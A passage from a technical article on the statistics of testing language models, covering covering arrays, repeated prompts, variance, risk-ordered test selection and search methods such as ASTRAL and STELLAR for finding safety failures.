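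The guarantee also makes a clean result easier to interpret. If all 45 rows of the array pass, the tester can rule out every reliable trigger of up to three settings. If 45 random rows pass, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 6.4% of cells fail, so a three-way trigger that makes one cell in 27 fail is still quite possible.

Testers can split the budget between a covering array and random sampling. The strength-3 array takes 45 of the 600 calls. If the tester draws the other 555 prompts from real use and keeps the two sets of results separate, the confidence interval on the failure rate is only about 4% wider than if all 600 came from real use. With 20 languages, the array can take up to 283 calls, which would leave 317 and make the interval almost 40% wider.

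## Running several prompts for each combination

Software testers usually run each row of a covering array once because they assume, as JMP's manual does, that a repeat would give the same result. Dougherty (2020), in *Genetic Algorithms for Redundancy in Interaction Testing*, notes that this assumption is often unrealistic when the testing environment contains noise or randomness. With a language model, the result can change between runs of the same prompt and between prompts in the same cell. For example, a request to check a bank transfer and a request to tidy a spreadsheet could both fit a cell that combines Swahili, finance and code execution, but the assistant might run an unrequested command for only one of them.

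### How many prompts it takes to see a failure

If the triggered failure rate is q, then n independent prompts that contain the trigger all pass with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, this has to be 0.05 or less, which gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q).

For small q, this is about 3/q. The table also shows how many calls it takes to run that many prompts in every row of the 45-row array from the running example.

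| Triggered failure rate q | Prompts needed | Calls for all 45 rows |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 225 |
| 20% | 14 | 630 |
| 10% | 29 | 1,305 |
| 5% | 59 | 2,655 |
| 1% | 299 | 13,455 |

The last column assumes the worst case, where the trigger appears in only one row. The 600-call budget allows 13 prompts per row. Thirteen prompts have a 94% chance of showing a failure that occurs 20% of the time, but the chance falls to 49% for a 5% failure rate and 12% for a 1% rate. If all 13 prompts pass, the tester can rule out only failure rates above about 21% for that row, with 95% confidence.

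The tester needs more prompts if the grader misses some failures. Ugarte and colleagues tested language models as graders for *ASTRAL*, and the best, GPT-3.5, recognised about 90% of 353 unsafe replies. With that grader, a failure that occurs in 5% of replies is detected in 4.5%, so the tester needs 66 prompts instead of 59.

### Arrays with a higher index

The tester can use an array of index λ, in which each t-way combination appears at least λ times, instead of repeating every row. If every appearance uses a new prompt, a t-way trigger has at least a 1 − (1 − q)^λ chance of causing a visible failure.

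Such an array needs at least λ·vᵗ rows, because each of the vᵗ joint settings of t factors has to appear λ times. It never needs more than λ times the rows of the smallest ordinary array, because the tester can run that array λ times. In between, Calbert and Dougherty (2022), in *Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index*, extend the argument about random tables. If p = 1/vᵗ is the chance that a random row contains a given combination, the expected number of combinations that appear fewer than λ times in N rows is

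C(k,t) · vᵗ · Σ C(N,i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to λ − 1.

An array of index λ exists as soon as this falls below 1. With λ = 1, it is the simple bound from before. For the running example at strength 3, the figures are:

| Index λ | Minimum possible rows | 45-row array run λ times | Random-table bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 45 | 215 |
| 2 | 54 | 90 | 280 |
| 3 | 81 | 135 | 336 |
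| 5 | 135 | 225 | 435 |
| 10 | 270 | 450 | 654 |

The random-table bound grows much more slowly than λ. Covering every combination ten times takes about three times as many random rows as covering each once, because by the time the last few combinations appear, the others have already appeared many times. Calbert and Dougherty prove that, for fixed strength and number of levels, the size of the smallest array grows in proportion to log k + λ rather than λ·log k. In their example of 2,000 seven-level factors at strength 6, raising λ from 1 to 10 increases the bound by 52%, from 5,964,087 rows to 9,073,425.

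The bound is too loose to help a tester with ten factors, since running the 45-row array ten times takes fewer rows. Repairing a shorter random table lowers the bound, as it does for ordinary arrays. At index 2, this reduces the bound for the running example from 280 rows to about 230, but running the 45-row array twice takes only 90.

A specially built array can do better than both. The 81-row array that sets six factors by formula contains every three-way combination exactly three times (index 3), which is the fewest rows possible for that index. Repeating the 45-row array three times takes 135 rows. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 20% of the time its trigger appears, the tester needs 14 appearances of the trigger. Five passes through the 81-row array give 15 appearances in 405 calls, while the 45-row array needs 630 calls to guarantee 14.

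Dougherty found a similar saving for the Unix *sort* command, which has 18 on/off options. The smallest strength-2 array has 8 rows, so running it five times takes 40 tests. A search that combined several construction methods produced an array of index 5 with 27 rows.

### Repeats that come free

Arrays repeat many combinations even when the tester doesn't plan the repeats. Each row contains one of the vᵐ possible settings of each group of m factors, so an m-way combination appears N/vᵐ times on average in N rows, however the tester chose the rows.

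| Rows | Single setting | Pair | Triple | Four-way combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 15 | 5 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 159 | 53 | 17.7 | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| 215 | 71.7 | 23.9 | 8.0 | 2.7 |
| 600 | 200 | 66.7 | 22.2 | 7.4 |

With 215 rows, for example, each pair of settings appears about 24 times. If two settings together trigger a failure in about 12% of the runs that contain both, running every row once gives a 95% chance of seeing it.

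A random row contains the trigger and fails with probability q/vᵐ, so the tester needs about 3·vᵐ/q rows for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. The 600 calls are enough for a two-way trigger with a failure rate of at least 4.5%, a three-way trigger with at least 13.4%, or a four-way trigger with at least 40%. Each extra factor in the trigger triples the lowest failure rate that the tester can reliably detect.

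### New rows or the same rows again

The average number of times a combination appears depends only on N, so a repeated array and a set of new rows of the same size differ in how they distribute those appearances. An even distribution is better because each further appearance raises the chance of seeing a failure by less than the one before. At a 20% failure rate, two triggers that appear three times each both have a 49% chance of causing a visible failure. If one appears once and the other five times, the chances are 20% and 67%, or 44% on average.

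Repeating identical rows spreads the calls least evenly, because every combination missing from the array stays missing. The 45-row array includes between 33% and 56% of the four-way combinations, even after 13 runs. The tester can fix this without extra calls by randomly reshuffling each factor's levels before each pass. For example, the second pass might use Swahili wherever the first used English, English wherever it used Spanish, and Spanish wherever it used Swahili. Relabelling levels doesn't affect coverage, so every pass still contains every three-way combination and has at least a one-in-three chance of including any given four-way combination. Over 13 passes, the chance of including it at least once is at least 99.5%. For a given five-way combination, the chance is at least 78%, whereas the original rows include 11–19% of five-way combinations.

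New rows also protect against exceptions, such as the hostile user who prevents the failure in the earlier example. If the only row with Swahili, twenty turns and code execution also has a hostile user, all 13 runs of that row will pass. With reshuffling, the same three settings will usually appear with a neutral or friendly user in some passes through the array.

Repeating the same cell is still useful when the tester wants to learn about that cell in particular. A single failure in a set of new rows doesn't show whether its cell always fails or fails one time in five, but a few more calls to that cell would. Repeating a cell can also save money when new cells are expensive to set up, for instance because someone has to configure a new set of tools.

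### *ASTRAL*'s safety tests

*ASTRAL* usually runs three prompts for each of its 420 combinations. In *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (2025), Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues applied it to a pre-release version of o3-mini. They ran three prompts per combination from each of three versions of the generator, then 15 per combination from the best version. Of the 10,080 replies, they confirmed 87 as unsafe after checking the flagged ones by hand.

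Three prompts have a 95% chance of showing a failure only if the combination fails at least 63% of the time. With fifteen prompts, that threshold falls to 18%. To detect a 5% failure rate in each combination with the same confidence, *ASTRAL* would need 24,780 prompts, more than twice as many as the whole study used.

The design is much more sensitive to simpler triggers because it repeats them without extra prompts. In the 15-prompt run, each pair of category and style appears in 75 prompts, enough to detect a 4% failure rate, and each category appears in 450, enough for 0.7%. The confirmed failures were concentrated by category. Controversial topics and politics had 29 in 450 prompts and terrorism had 10, while the other twelve categories had 16 between them in 5,400.

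The politics result also shows how much the choice of prompts matters within a combination. The earlier prompts, written in November 2024, produced only 4 confirmed failures in 270 in this category, a quarter of the later rate. Arrieta and colleagues suggest that the later failures came from prompts about recent news, such as a pardon by Donald Trump. Web search may also explain some of the difference, since two of the three earlier generator versions lacked it. But running the November prompts more times would not have tested any of the January topics.

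In the 15-prompt run, OpenAI's interface rejected 2,457 of the 6,300 prompts as policy violations, and these probably never reached the model. Arrieta and colleagues counted them as safe, which is reasonable for a test of the whole service. If they are excluded, the run tested the model with about nine prompts per combination on average.

Ugarte and colleagues mention that *ASTRAL* could use pairwise selection instead of testing every combination. With 14, 6 and 5 levels, 84 combinations are enough to cover all pairs, so the usual 1,260 calls would allow 15 prompts for each. Both designs have 15 prompts for every pair of category and style, but the pairwise design leaves out 336 of the 420 three-way combinations. Pairwise selection therefore makes sense for *ASTRAL* only if the tester uses it to make fewer calls.

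### New prompts or more samples of one prompt

The detection formula assumes that each call uses an independent prompt. Sampling one prompt several times is often cheaper but less informative. Suppose that among prompts containing the trigger, one in four fails 80% of the time and the others never fail, so q is 20%. Thirteen different prompts have a 94% chance of showing the failure. Thirteen samples of a single prompt have at most a 25% chance, because three prompts in four never fail.

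The two kinds of variation also affect the accuracy of an estimated failure rate. Let each prompt have its own failure probability. The between-prompt variance, σ_b², measures how much these probabilities differ from one prompt to another. The within-prompt variance, σ_w², measures how much the results vary when the tester runs the same prompt again. For pass/fail results, the two add up to q(1 − q). If the tester writes n prompts and samples s responses to each, the estimated rate has variance

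(σ_b² + σ_w²/s) / n.

More samples per prompt reduce only the σ_w² term of the variance, while more prompts reduce both terms. With a fixed total of T = n·s calls, for n prompts and s samples of each, the variance is (s·σ_b² + σ_w²)/T, which is smallest at s = 1. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same result for a different statistic, assuming new prompts cost nothing beyond the call.

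If a prompt has its own cost, the best s can be larger than 1. Suppose writing a prompt costs as much as c calls, so a budget of B pays for n = B/(c + s) prompts. The variance is then (σ_b² + σ_w²/s)(c + s)/B. Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on s: σ_b²·s, which grows with s, and c·σ_w²/s, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

s = √(c · σ_w²/σ_b²).

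The table gives the best whole number of samples for two cases with a 20% failure rate. In the "very different" case, one prompt in four fails 80% of the time, as above, so σ_b² is 0.12 and σ_w² is 0.04. In the "similar" case, half of the prompts fail 10% of the time and half fail 30%, so σ_b² is 0.01 and σ_w² is 0.15.

| Cost of a new prompt | Very different prompts | Similar prompts |
|---|---|---|
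| 0.1 calls | 1 | 1 |
| 1 call | 1 | 4 |
| 20 calls | 3 | 17 |

A language model might need about one call to write a prompt. The 20-call case could be a twenty-turn conversation in which the assistant has to reply to each turn before the tester can send the message that matters. With 600 calls and similar prompts, taking 17 samples from each conversation instead of one reduces the standard error (the typical error of the estimate) from 7.5 percentage points to 3.4. With very different prompts, the best number of samples is three, which only reduces it to 7.1.

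Testers can overestimate their evidence by counting every sample as a separate prompt. By the variance formula, 12 samples of one prompt provide about as much information as 7 separate prompts in the "similar" case, but only 1.3 in the "very different" case. A confidence interval that treats them as 12 separate prompts would be much too narrow.

The formula applies when the prompts represent a larger population. If the tester cares only about a fixed list of prompts, the between-prompt term disappears once they have all run, and only more samples per prompt can improve the estimate. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) gives the general version, in which this term shrinks steadily as the tester runs more of the list.

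Estimating an average rate also requires a different allocation of calls across cells than finding rare failures does. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, recommends running a small pilot and then sampling each question in proportion to its standard deviation. A prompt that fails 20% of the time would then get about four times as many calls as one that fails 1% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing each failure at least once, the tester would instead need 14 calls for the first and 299 for the second.

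### How large the two variances are in practice

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated the sources of variance in MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Differences between questions made up 43.4% of the variance, and the wording of the instructions 0.5%. Asking each question three times had negligible benefit. Using the same budget for more questions, then for other wordings once the 200 available questions ran out, halved the error compared with the standard single-wording evaluation.

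Messing's formula also has a separate term for wording, which shrinks only when the tester uses more wordings. In a covering array, a level often has one fixed text. If every row with the customer-service persona uses the same system prompt, running more rows won't show whether a failure depends on that prompt's wording.

For safety tests, the grader may cause more variance than the wording or repeated calls. Messing had three models grade 141 fixed pairs of prompts and replies, so the results describe the grading, not the tested models. Disagreement between graders about particular replies accounted for 43.9% of the variance, while the wording of the grading prompt and the randomness setting each accounted for less than 5%. Using three graders and three wordings, with no repeats, cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and eight repeats of everything cut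 it by only a further 3%, at 120 times the cost.

Repeated responses to refusal prompts also seem to vary little. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) sent GPT-4o-mini 100 harmful requests and found nearly the same refusal behaviour on all of them. For agents that carried out simulated household tasks or searched the web for answers, success on some tasks varied substantially between runs. The assistant in the running example, which uses tools over many turns, is probably closer to these agents.

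The balance can differ even between tasks with the same average score. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) gives guidance on statistical models for AI evaluation, based on results from 22 language models. The language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of reasoning questions, one about simple tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table questions, their answers were more consistent when a question was repeated, but their performance varied more from one question to another. By the formula above, repeated samples would be more useful for the logic questions.

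The guidance distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions, and recommends that evaluators state which they are estimating. A tester looking for failures needs the population estimate, because the prompts in a cell are only a sample of those that would fit it. NIST suggests generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the variance between and within questions together. These models often give narrower confidence intervals than simple averages, but rely on more assumptions about the data.

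One good reason to repeat some prompts, even when new ones are easy to add, is to check whether runs of the same prompt agree. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If the five runs of each task always agreed, one run per task would give the exact score for all 4,400 runs. Because the tester can't know this in advance, the paper's method runs every task once and a random quarter of them a second time, for 1,100 runs in total. In 15 of 16 model configurations, this gave narrower confidence intervals than picking runs at random, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The intervals cover only the planned runs, so they don't describe how the model would do on new tasks.

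A tester can use the same kind of check to choose s. If a prompt fails with probability p, two samples of it disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of one sample. The within-prompt variance σ_w² is therefore half the share of pairs that disagree. Suppose the tester runs 100 prompts twice, 20% of the responses fail, and 8 pairs disagree. Then σ_w² is about 0.04. The total variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so σ_b² is about 0.12. These are the values for the "very different" prompts above, so one sample per prompt is best unless prompts are expensive.

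This pilot would take a third of the 600 calls. Messing's smallest recommended pilot is about the same size, at 180 calls (30 items, two wordings and three repeats). A rough estimate of the variance ratio is good enough, because s depends on its square root, so an estimate four times too high only doubles s. However, the pilot has to use prompts that sometimes fail, because in a cell where every response passes, all the pairs agree and both variance estimates are zero.

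## Letting earlier results choose the next tests

A covering array and a random suite are both built as if every combination were equally likely to cause a failure, and neither changes even if every failure in the first 50 calls involves Swahili. This leaves useful evidence unused, because failures tend to cluster. Wan and Wang measured this clustering in their image-question tests. Of the questions that the two Qwen models answered correctly under every change applied alone, 20–22% failed in at least two of the 400 conditions that combined an image change with a text change. The figure would be about 4% if every question had the same small chance of failing in every condition.

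A tester who has found one failure can therefore expect to find more by trying similar cells. If results from an earlier model are available, the tester can start with the settings that made that model fail. In Wan and Wang's data, 25 tests chosen from other models' failures found about as many of the vulnerable questions as 100 tests chosen by a fixed rule.

### Raising the strength in stages

The most cautious way to use earlier results is to start with a low-strength array and raise the strength later, keeping the rows already run. Suppose the tester in the running example runs the 14-row strength-2 array. The next stage needs rows only for the three-way combinations that those 14 rows left out. A generator that adds one row at a time can easily produce them. It takes the existing rows as input, marks their three-way combinations as covered, and adds rows until none are missing.

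The 14 rows cover between 1,080 and 1,680 of the 3,240 three-way combinations. Even if the tester ignored this coverage and also ran the whole 45-row array, the total would be 59 tests, so staging adds at most 14 tests. Going on to strength 4 brings the total to at most 218 tests, compared with 159 for running the strength-4 array directly.

In return, the tester has a complete coverage guarantee at the end of each stage. If the tester instead stops a strength-4 array after 59 rows, those rows may not even contain every pair. For example, if the generator sorted the rows by language, the first 53 might all be in English.

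The results of one stage also affect the decision about the next. Suppose that orders 1 to 5 have the earlier probabilities (20%, 35%, 25%, 15% and 5%) and that the trigger always causes the failure. If all 14 rows pass, orders 1 and 2 are impossible, and a remaining failure has order 3 with a probability of 40–50%, order 4 with 35–45%, and order 5 with about 15%. The tester now has reason to expect a higher-order failure if there is one, but a failure is also less likely to exist. A tester who started with a 50% chance of a failure would now put it at about 25%. Both updates are much weaker if the triggered failure rate is low, because many pairs appear in only one or two of the 14 rows.

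Arif and colleagues predict the later stages instead of running them. Each of their tests applies a set of changes, such as blur and low contrast, to many inputs and records the model's accuracy. Three kinds of change, each at six severity levels (including zero), give 216 tests. They run the 91 tests with at most two changes, train a random forest (a prediction method that averages many decision trees) on the results, and predict the accuracy on the 125 tests that combine all three. This cuts model calls by 58%, or by 60–80% on most tasks if each test also stops once its accuracy estimate settles.

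Arif and colleagues also found that forests trained on tests with few changes predicted the remaining tests better than forests trained on the same number of randomly chosen tests. The forest had seen no tests in which all three changes were fairly severe, and its largest error in that region was about 11 percentage points. They warn that the method can go wrong when three changes interact in a way that pairs don't reveal, and they found that adding a modest number of three-change tests improves the predictions. Because the predictions are averages, they are best used to suggest which settings to test next.

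### Putting the most useful rows first

A tester may have to stop before finishing an array, for instance because long conversations cost more than expected. Ordering the rows well makes a partial run more useful. Petke, Cohen and colleagues (2013), in *Efficiency and Early Fault Detection*, studied this on the five Unix programs mentioned earlier. They put the row with the most t-way combinations first, then repeatedly added the row that covered the most new combinations, breaking ties at random. The t used for ordering doesn't have to match the array's strength, so a tester can order a strength-4 array by pairs.

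If the tester stops after n of N rows, this method guarantees that those rows cover at least n/N of the combinations. The rows still to run always contain all the missing combinations, so the row that covers the most of them covers at least an average share. For example, the first 53 rows of the 159-row array cover at least one-third of the four-way combinations.

This guarantee is weak by itself, since 53 random rows would include 48% on average. The orderings in the 2013 experiments did far better than their guarantee. With the 356-row strength-4 array for *grep*, for example, the rows completed so far contained about 91% of the four-way combinations, averaged over the whole run, compared with about 50% from the guarantee alone. Ordering by pairs instead of larger groups changed such averages by at most about four percentage points, so the simplest ordering is usually good enough.

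Petke and colleagues also ran the ordered arrays on versions of the programs with planted faults. For *flex*, the 26 tests of the strength-2 array found 92% of the faults, and the 180 tests of the strength-5 array found 100%. The first 45 strength-5 tests found 94–96%, and the first 90 found every fault under three of the four orderings. Averaged over the five programs, strength 2 found 95.8% of the faults and strength 5 found all of them.

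No ordering was consistently the quickest to find faults. The experiment had little chance of showing a difference between them, because some programs had very few faults. The percentages for *gzip* change in steps of 20 points, which suggests it had only five faults. Petke and colleagues recommend high strength when there is time for thorough testing, and say low strength is no worse for finding the first faults quickly.

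Research on software gives some support to the earlier suggestion of comparing suites by the share of combinations they contain. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, generated 295,624 test suites for eight open-source projects and checked which measures of a suite correlated with the faults it detected. The share of combinations was a valid predictor, and measures based on how the tests are distributed generally took less computation. Tests on models can behave very differently from tests on software.

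### A risk order learned from other models

The clearest evidence for using past failures to choose tests comes from the full version of Wan and Wang's experiment. They took 1,500 questions about pictures from three public datasets and applied five types of image change (blur, noise, compression, brightness, and contrast) and five types of text change (typing errors, neighbouring keys, look-alike characters, spacing and punctuation, and capital letters). Each type had four severity levels, so each question had 20 image changes, 20 text changes, and 400 combinations of the two. With the original, that made 441 versions of each question. They ran every version on four models and collected about 2.6 million responses.

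They could then replay any testing strategy on the stored answers. They kept only the questions that passed the original and all 40 single changes, which left 540 for Qwen2.5-VL and 658 for Qwen3-VL. Of these, 155 and 170, respectively, failed in at least one joint condition. Each strategy got 25 joint tests per question.

To rank the 400 conditions by risk, Wan and Wang divided the images into five groups. In four of the groups, they counted how often each condition caused a failure. They ranked the conditions by that count and tested the ranking on the fifth group. In one version, the counts came only from the other three models, so the model under test contributed no joint results. The table shows the share of affected questions that each strategy found.

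| How the 25 tests were chosen | BLIP-2 | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 46% | 40% | 43% | 44% |
| Strength-2 covering arrays (average of 64) | 51% | 55% | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 61% | 68% | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from the other three models | 66% | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Order learned from the same model | 70% | 78% | 81% | 81% |

The learned order beat starting with the strongest changes by 11 to 15 percentage points on three of the models. For BLIP-2, the 5-point gain could be due to chance, since only 89 of its questions were affected. The advantage was largest with very few tests. After ten tests, the order learned from other models had found about 70% of the affected Qwen questions, versus about 30% for strongest-first. By 200 tests, the two were almost level.

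The covering arrays did poorly because many of these questions had only triggers of order 3 or 4, which a strength-2 array can miss. Each 25-row array tests every pair of image-change and text-change types exactly once, at one of the 16 pairs of severity levels. An affected question failed in only six or seven of its 400 conditions on average, so an array might test blur with neighbouring-key errors at mild severity and miss a failure that occurs only when the blur is strong. A strength-3 array would have needed at least 100 tests per question, and a strength-4 array would have needed all 400.

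Coverage was also a poor guide to which suite was better. The 25 conditions with both changes at maximum severity contain only 46 of the 121 two-way combinations (38%), whereas the arrays contain all of them. But those 25 conditions found 59% and 63% of the affected questions for the two Qwen models, more than the arrays averaged. The table's figures for strongest-first are slightly higher because some changes leave a short question unaltered, and there Wan and Wang skipped these duplicates and moved on to the next condition.

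Testing only the strongest changes misses some failures. The 25 conditions with the image change at maximum and the text change one level lower found more than half of the failing Qwen2.5-VL questions that the 25 maximum conditions had missed. Each severity level was a separate random draw, so a stronger typing error may alter different words from a milder one, and the stronger test doesn't include the weaker one.

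Learning the order takes a large amount of earlier data. For each split of the images, collecting results from the other three models took 327,000 to 420,000 calls, and collecting them from the same model took 62,000 to 154,000. Applying the learned order to a new model then takes 10,000 to 13,000 calls for 300 questions, mostly for the original questions and the single changes. The method therefore makes sense for a developer who tests every new version and already has the old results. The tester with 600 calls could not collect that much data, but could use data that someone else had published.

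The failures seem to be real. When Wan and Wang reran them, roughly 90% recurred, and 151 of the 155 affected questions for Qwen2.5-VL and 161 of the 170 for Qwen3-VL still failed in at least one condition. They also reviewed 71 failures by hand, all from questions whose status depended on a single failed condition, and judged 57 valid.

It is less clear how far the result applies beyond this setting. The four models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and gave only short answers. Each change had just one version per image and severity level, so another draw of typing errors could have moved the failures to other conditions. The learned order does work on images that were not used in the ranking, which suggests that it captures something general about the conditions.

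### Searching from one failure to the next

A tester without results from earlier models can collect them during the test. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR*, do this with an evolutionary search that works in rounds:

1. The program draws 20 cells at random. A language model writes a prompt for each one, and the system under test replies.
2. A second model grades each reply. In the safety tests, the grade runs from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe).
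3. The program compares cells in small groups and selects those with the worst replies as parents.
4. It creates new cells by swapping settings between pairs of parents, and occasionally changes a setting at random.
5. It runs the new cells, keeps those with the worst grades for the next round, and repeats until time runs out. It also removes prompts that are nearly identical to others.

In the running example, suppose the search has found a cell that contains the Swahili trigger. The safety tests changed each setting with a probability of 12%. At that rate, a copy of the cell keeps all three trigger settings at least 68% of the time, before any swapping with other parents, while a random cell contains them 4% of the time. One failure therefore leads quickly to many others, but most of them have the same cause.

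The search needs a signal that it is getting closer to a failure before it finds the first one. In the earlier additive example, the assistant rarely runs an unrequested command until all three settings are combined. Until then, a tester who records only pass or fail would see almost only passes, and the search would do no better than random sampling. A graded score helps if the replies get visibly worse as more of the triggering settings are combined, for example if the assistant offers to run the command before it actually runs one. Sorokin and colleagues use graded scores during the search because they found pass/fail results insufficient to guide it.

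They compared the search with random sampling, with suites based on four-way combinations, and with *ASTRAL* in its own area, safety testing. Each method had two hours per run on the safety tests and three on an in-car navigation assistant, or roughly 1,000 tests. The search found 2.5 times as many failures as the alternatives on average, and up to 4.3 times as many. In the safety tests, the four-way suites did about as well as random sampling, and *ASTRAL* did better than both on only two of the six models.

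A method can find more failures but fewer kinds of failure. Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar failures and counted how many groups each method reached. On four of the six models in the safety tests, the search reached 79–86% of the groups, while random sampling reached 89–92% despite finding far fewer failures. On GPT-5-chat, the hardest model to break, the search reached 98% and random sampling 96%.

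Sorokin and colleagues later changed the search to reward variety by keeping an archive of failures and giving credit to prompts that differ from those in it. The search also regularly replaces the least useful cells with new random ones. In its "greedy" form, it draws several candidates for each place and takes the one furthest from the archive. They ran over a million tests on five systems, including two versions of an assistant that controls a car's windows, lights and heating.

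To compare variety fairly, they took equally large samples of each method's failures and calculated the share of failure groups that each sample reached.

| System | Original search | Greedy diverse search | Four-way suites | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of language models | 50% | 58% | 61% | 65% |
| Navigation, open-source | 75% | 86% | 85% | 82% |
| Navigation, industrial | 94% | 99% | 94% | 94% |
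| Car controls, open-source | 47% | 50% | 28% | 54% |
| Car controls, industrial | 95% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Average | 72% | 78% | 73% | 78% |

The greedy search matched random sampling on average and found more failures on most systems, but it found fewer than the original search. In the safety tests on GPT-4o, the original search found an average of 216 failures per run, the greedy search 114, the four-way suites 79 and random sampling 77. On the industrial car-control system, the search methods significantly outperformed the others with only one of the three models.

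The most extreme case was GPT-OSS-120B in the safety tests. The original search found 155 failures per run and random sampling found 21, but in samples of equal size, the search's failures covered 25% of the groups and random sampling's covered 54%. These percentages measure how concentrated the failures are, not how many kinds each method found in total, since the search's unsampled failures probably belong to some additional groups.

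Grading errors also make the raw counts less certain. GPT-4o-mini scored replies to guide the search, and in the safety tests it also decided afterwards which ones were failures. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed failures and false alarms, was 0.79 against human labels on a safety benchmark and 0.71 for navigation. A search for replies with bad grades will also tend to select replies that the grader wrongly marked down, so part of its lead over random sampling could be false alarms.

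### Combinations the search never reaches

Ranking cells by risk works best for finding failures that resemble earlier ones. Suppose the previous version of the assistant failed only in English, after long conversations. A ranking built on those results would put Swahili cells near the bottom of a list of 59,049, and the tester might never reach one in 600 calls. If all 600 passed, the tester would know only that the top 1% of the ranking showed no failures. Running the 45-row covering array would have tested every pair and triple of settings that includes Swahili.

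Wan and Wang's data show how often a risk order can miss failures. For Qwen2.5-VL, 7.5% of the questions that passed the 25 tests chosen by the learned order still failed under at least one of the 400 conditions. For Qwen3-VL, the figure was 6.5%. When testing started with the strongest changes, the figures were 12.3% and 10.1%, respectively. Wan and Wang could calculate these figures only because they had run all 400 conditions. In an ordinary evaluation, a tester who follows a risk order can't know what share of the failures the order skipped.

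Earlier results can also become outdated. Qwen2.5-VL answered 385 questions correctly in all 441 versions. Its successor, Qwen3-VL, is more accurate overall but failed 78 of those questions in at least one version, including 10 in their original form. The ranking of conditions carried over well between these models, but the individual questions that failed did not. If the developer adds a new tool to the assistant, however, no earlier model has results for it, so the ranking doesn't cover combinations that include it.

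The problem can get worse over several rounds of testing. If testers run only the combinations that failed before, they will record no failures elsewhere, and the next ranking will favor the same few settings even more strongly. Keeping some calls for combinations outside the ranking prevents this, as the random replacements do in the diversity-guided search.

A tester who also wants guaranteed coverage can run a covering array in order of risk. In the running example, the tester would use the earlier results to predict a failure rate for each of the 45 rows and run the riskiest first. Failures appear early if the predictions are good, and the complete array still covers every three-way combination even if they are wrong.

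## Whether the interaction order can be estimated well enough

Even if the tests in a covering array are run in order of risk, the tester still has to choose the array's strength. The tester in the running example did this using guessed probabilities for each interaction order. Setting the strength from the interaction order would make sense if a small pilot experiment could replace those guesses with measurements. Otherwise, methods that need no estimate, such as random sampling, become more attractive.

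### Fitting a model to a pilot

With a few factors, a tester can run every combination and fit a statistical model to the results, as Jadhav and colleagues could with their 27 prompt conditions. As the number of factors grows, the tester has to run only a fraction of the combinations, chosen so that the model's terms can still be estimated separately.

Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, did this for systems in which a language model answers questions from documents found by a search step. They varied eight parts of the system, with two to five options each, giving 30,720 configurations. They estimated that running all of them would cost over $600,000 in language-model fees, so they instead planned 242 runs with a D-optimal design, which picks the runs that make the statistical model's estimates as precise as possible.

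A pilot needs at least as many runs as the model has parameters. With all 28 pairwise interactions, Levy and colleagues' model has 232 parameters: one for the overall average, 22 for the separate effects of the options, and 209 for the pairs. The 242 planned runs were just enough, but 12 timed out, and the researchers dropped another 63 because one option had doubled the response time without improving the search results when they tested it separately. The remaining 167 runs were too few to estimate every pair. Dropping the option was reasonable given the slower responses, but an option with no effect by itself can still matter in combination with others, and the researchers had set out to measure these combined effects.

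The running example has the same problem. A model with all pairwise terms has 201 parameters, and adding the three-way terms brings it to 1,161. The tester can't estimate 1,161 parameters from 600 calls without assuming that most of them are zero.

Levy and colleagues therefore also used a simpler check, comparing the sum of the gains from techniques tested separately with the gain from using them together. The separate gains from three search techniques added up to 46.6%, but the combined system improved the results by 17.2%. Across 17 combinations, the median shortfall was 41%. This is good evidence that the techniques interact, but, like Jadhav and colleagues' figure for three prompt changes, it doesn't separate two-way from three-way interactions.

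The check is also sensitive to errors in the baseline. Jadhav and colleagues' prediction for three prompt changes equals the sum of the three single-change scores minus twice the plain prompt's score. An error in the plain score therefore counts double and shifts every prediction in the same direction. For GPT-4o-mini, all eight combinations scored below their predictions, by 7.6 points on average. If the plain prompt had solved five more of the 164 problems, the average gap would have been about 1.5 points. Because the eight results share a baseline, they are much weaker evidence than eight independent results would be.

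Arif and colleagues' formal test for independence checks whether the success rate under each pair of changes matches the product of the single rates, within sampling error. When the success rate r is above 50%, their approximation requires more than 9·r/(1 − r) inputs per test, which is 36 at a 20% failure rate and 891 at a 1% rate. In the running example, the baseline, 20 single changes and 180 pairs make 201 tests, or over 7,000 calls even at a 20% failure rate. None of these tests changes more than two factors from the baseline, so if the assistant fails only with Swahili, twenty turns and code execution together, none would trigger the failure and every pair would look independent.

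### Tracing a failure to its trigger

A tester can instead start from a failing cell and look for the smallest combination that explains the failure. The cell contains 120 three-way combinations, but the tester needs only ten new cells, each changing one factor and keeping the other nine the same. If the failure stops, the changed factor is part of the trigger, and the number of such factors is the interaction order. This works if the cell contains only one trigger. If it contains two that share no factors, changing any one factor leaves at least one trigger in place, so no factor will seem to matter.

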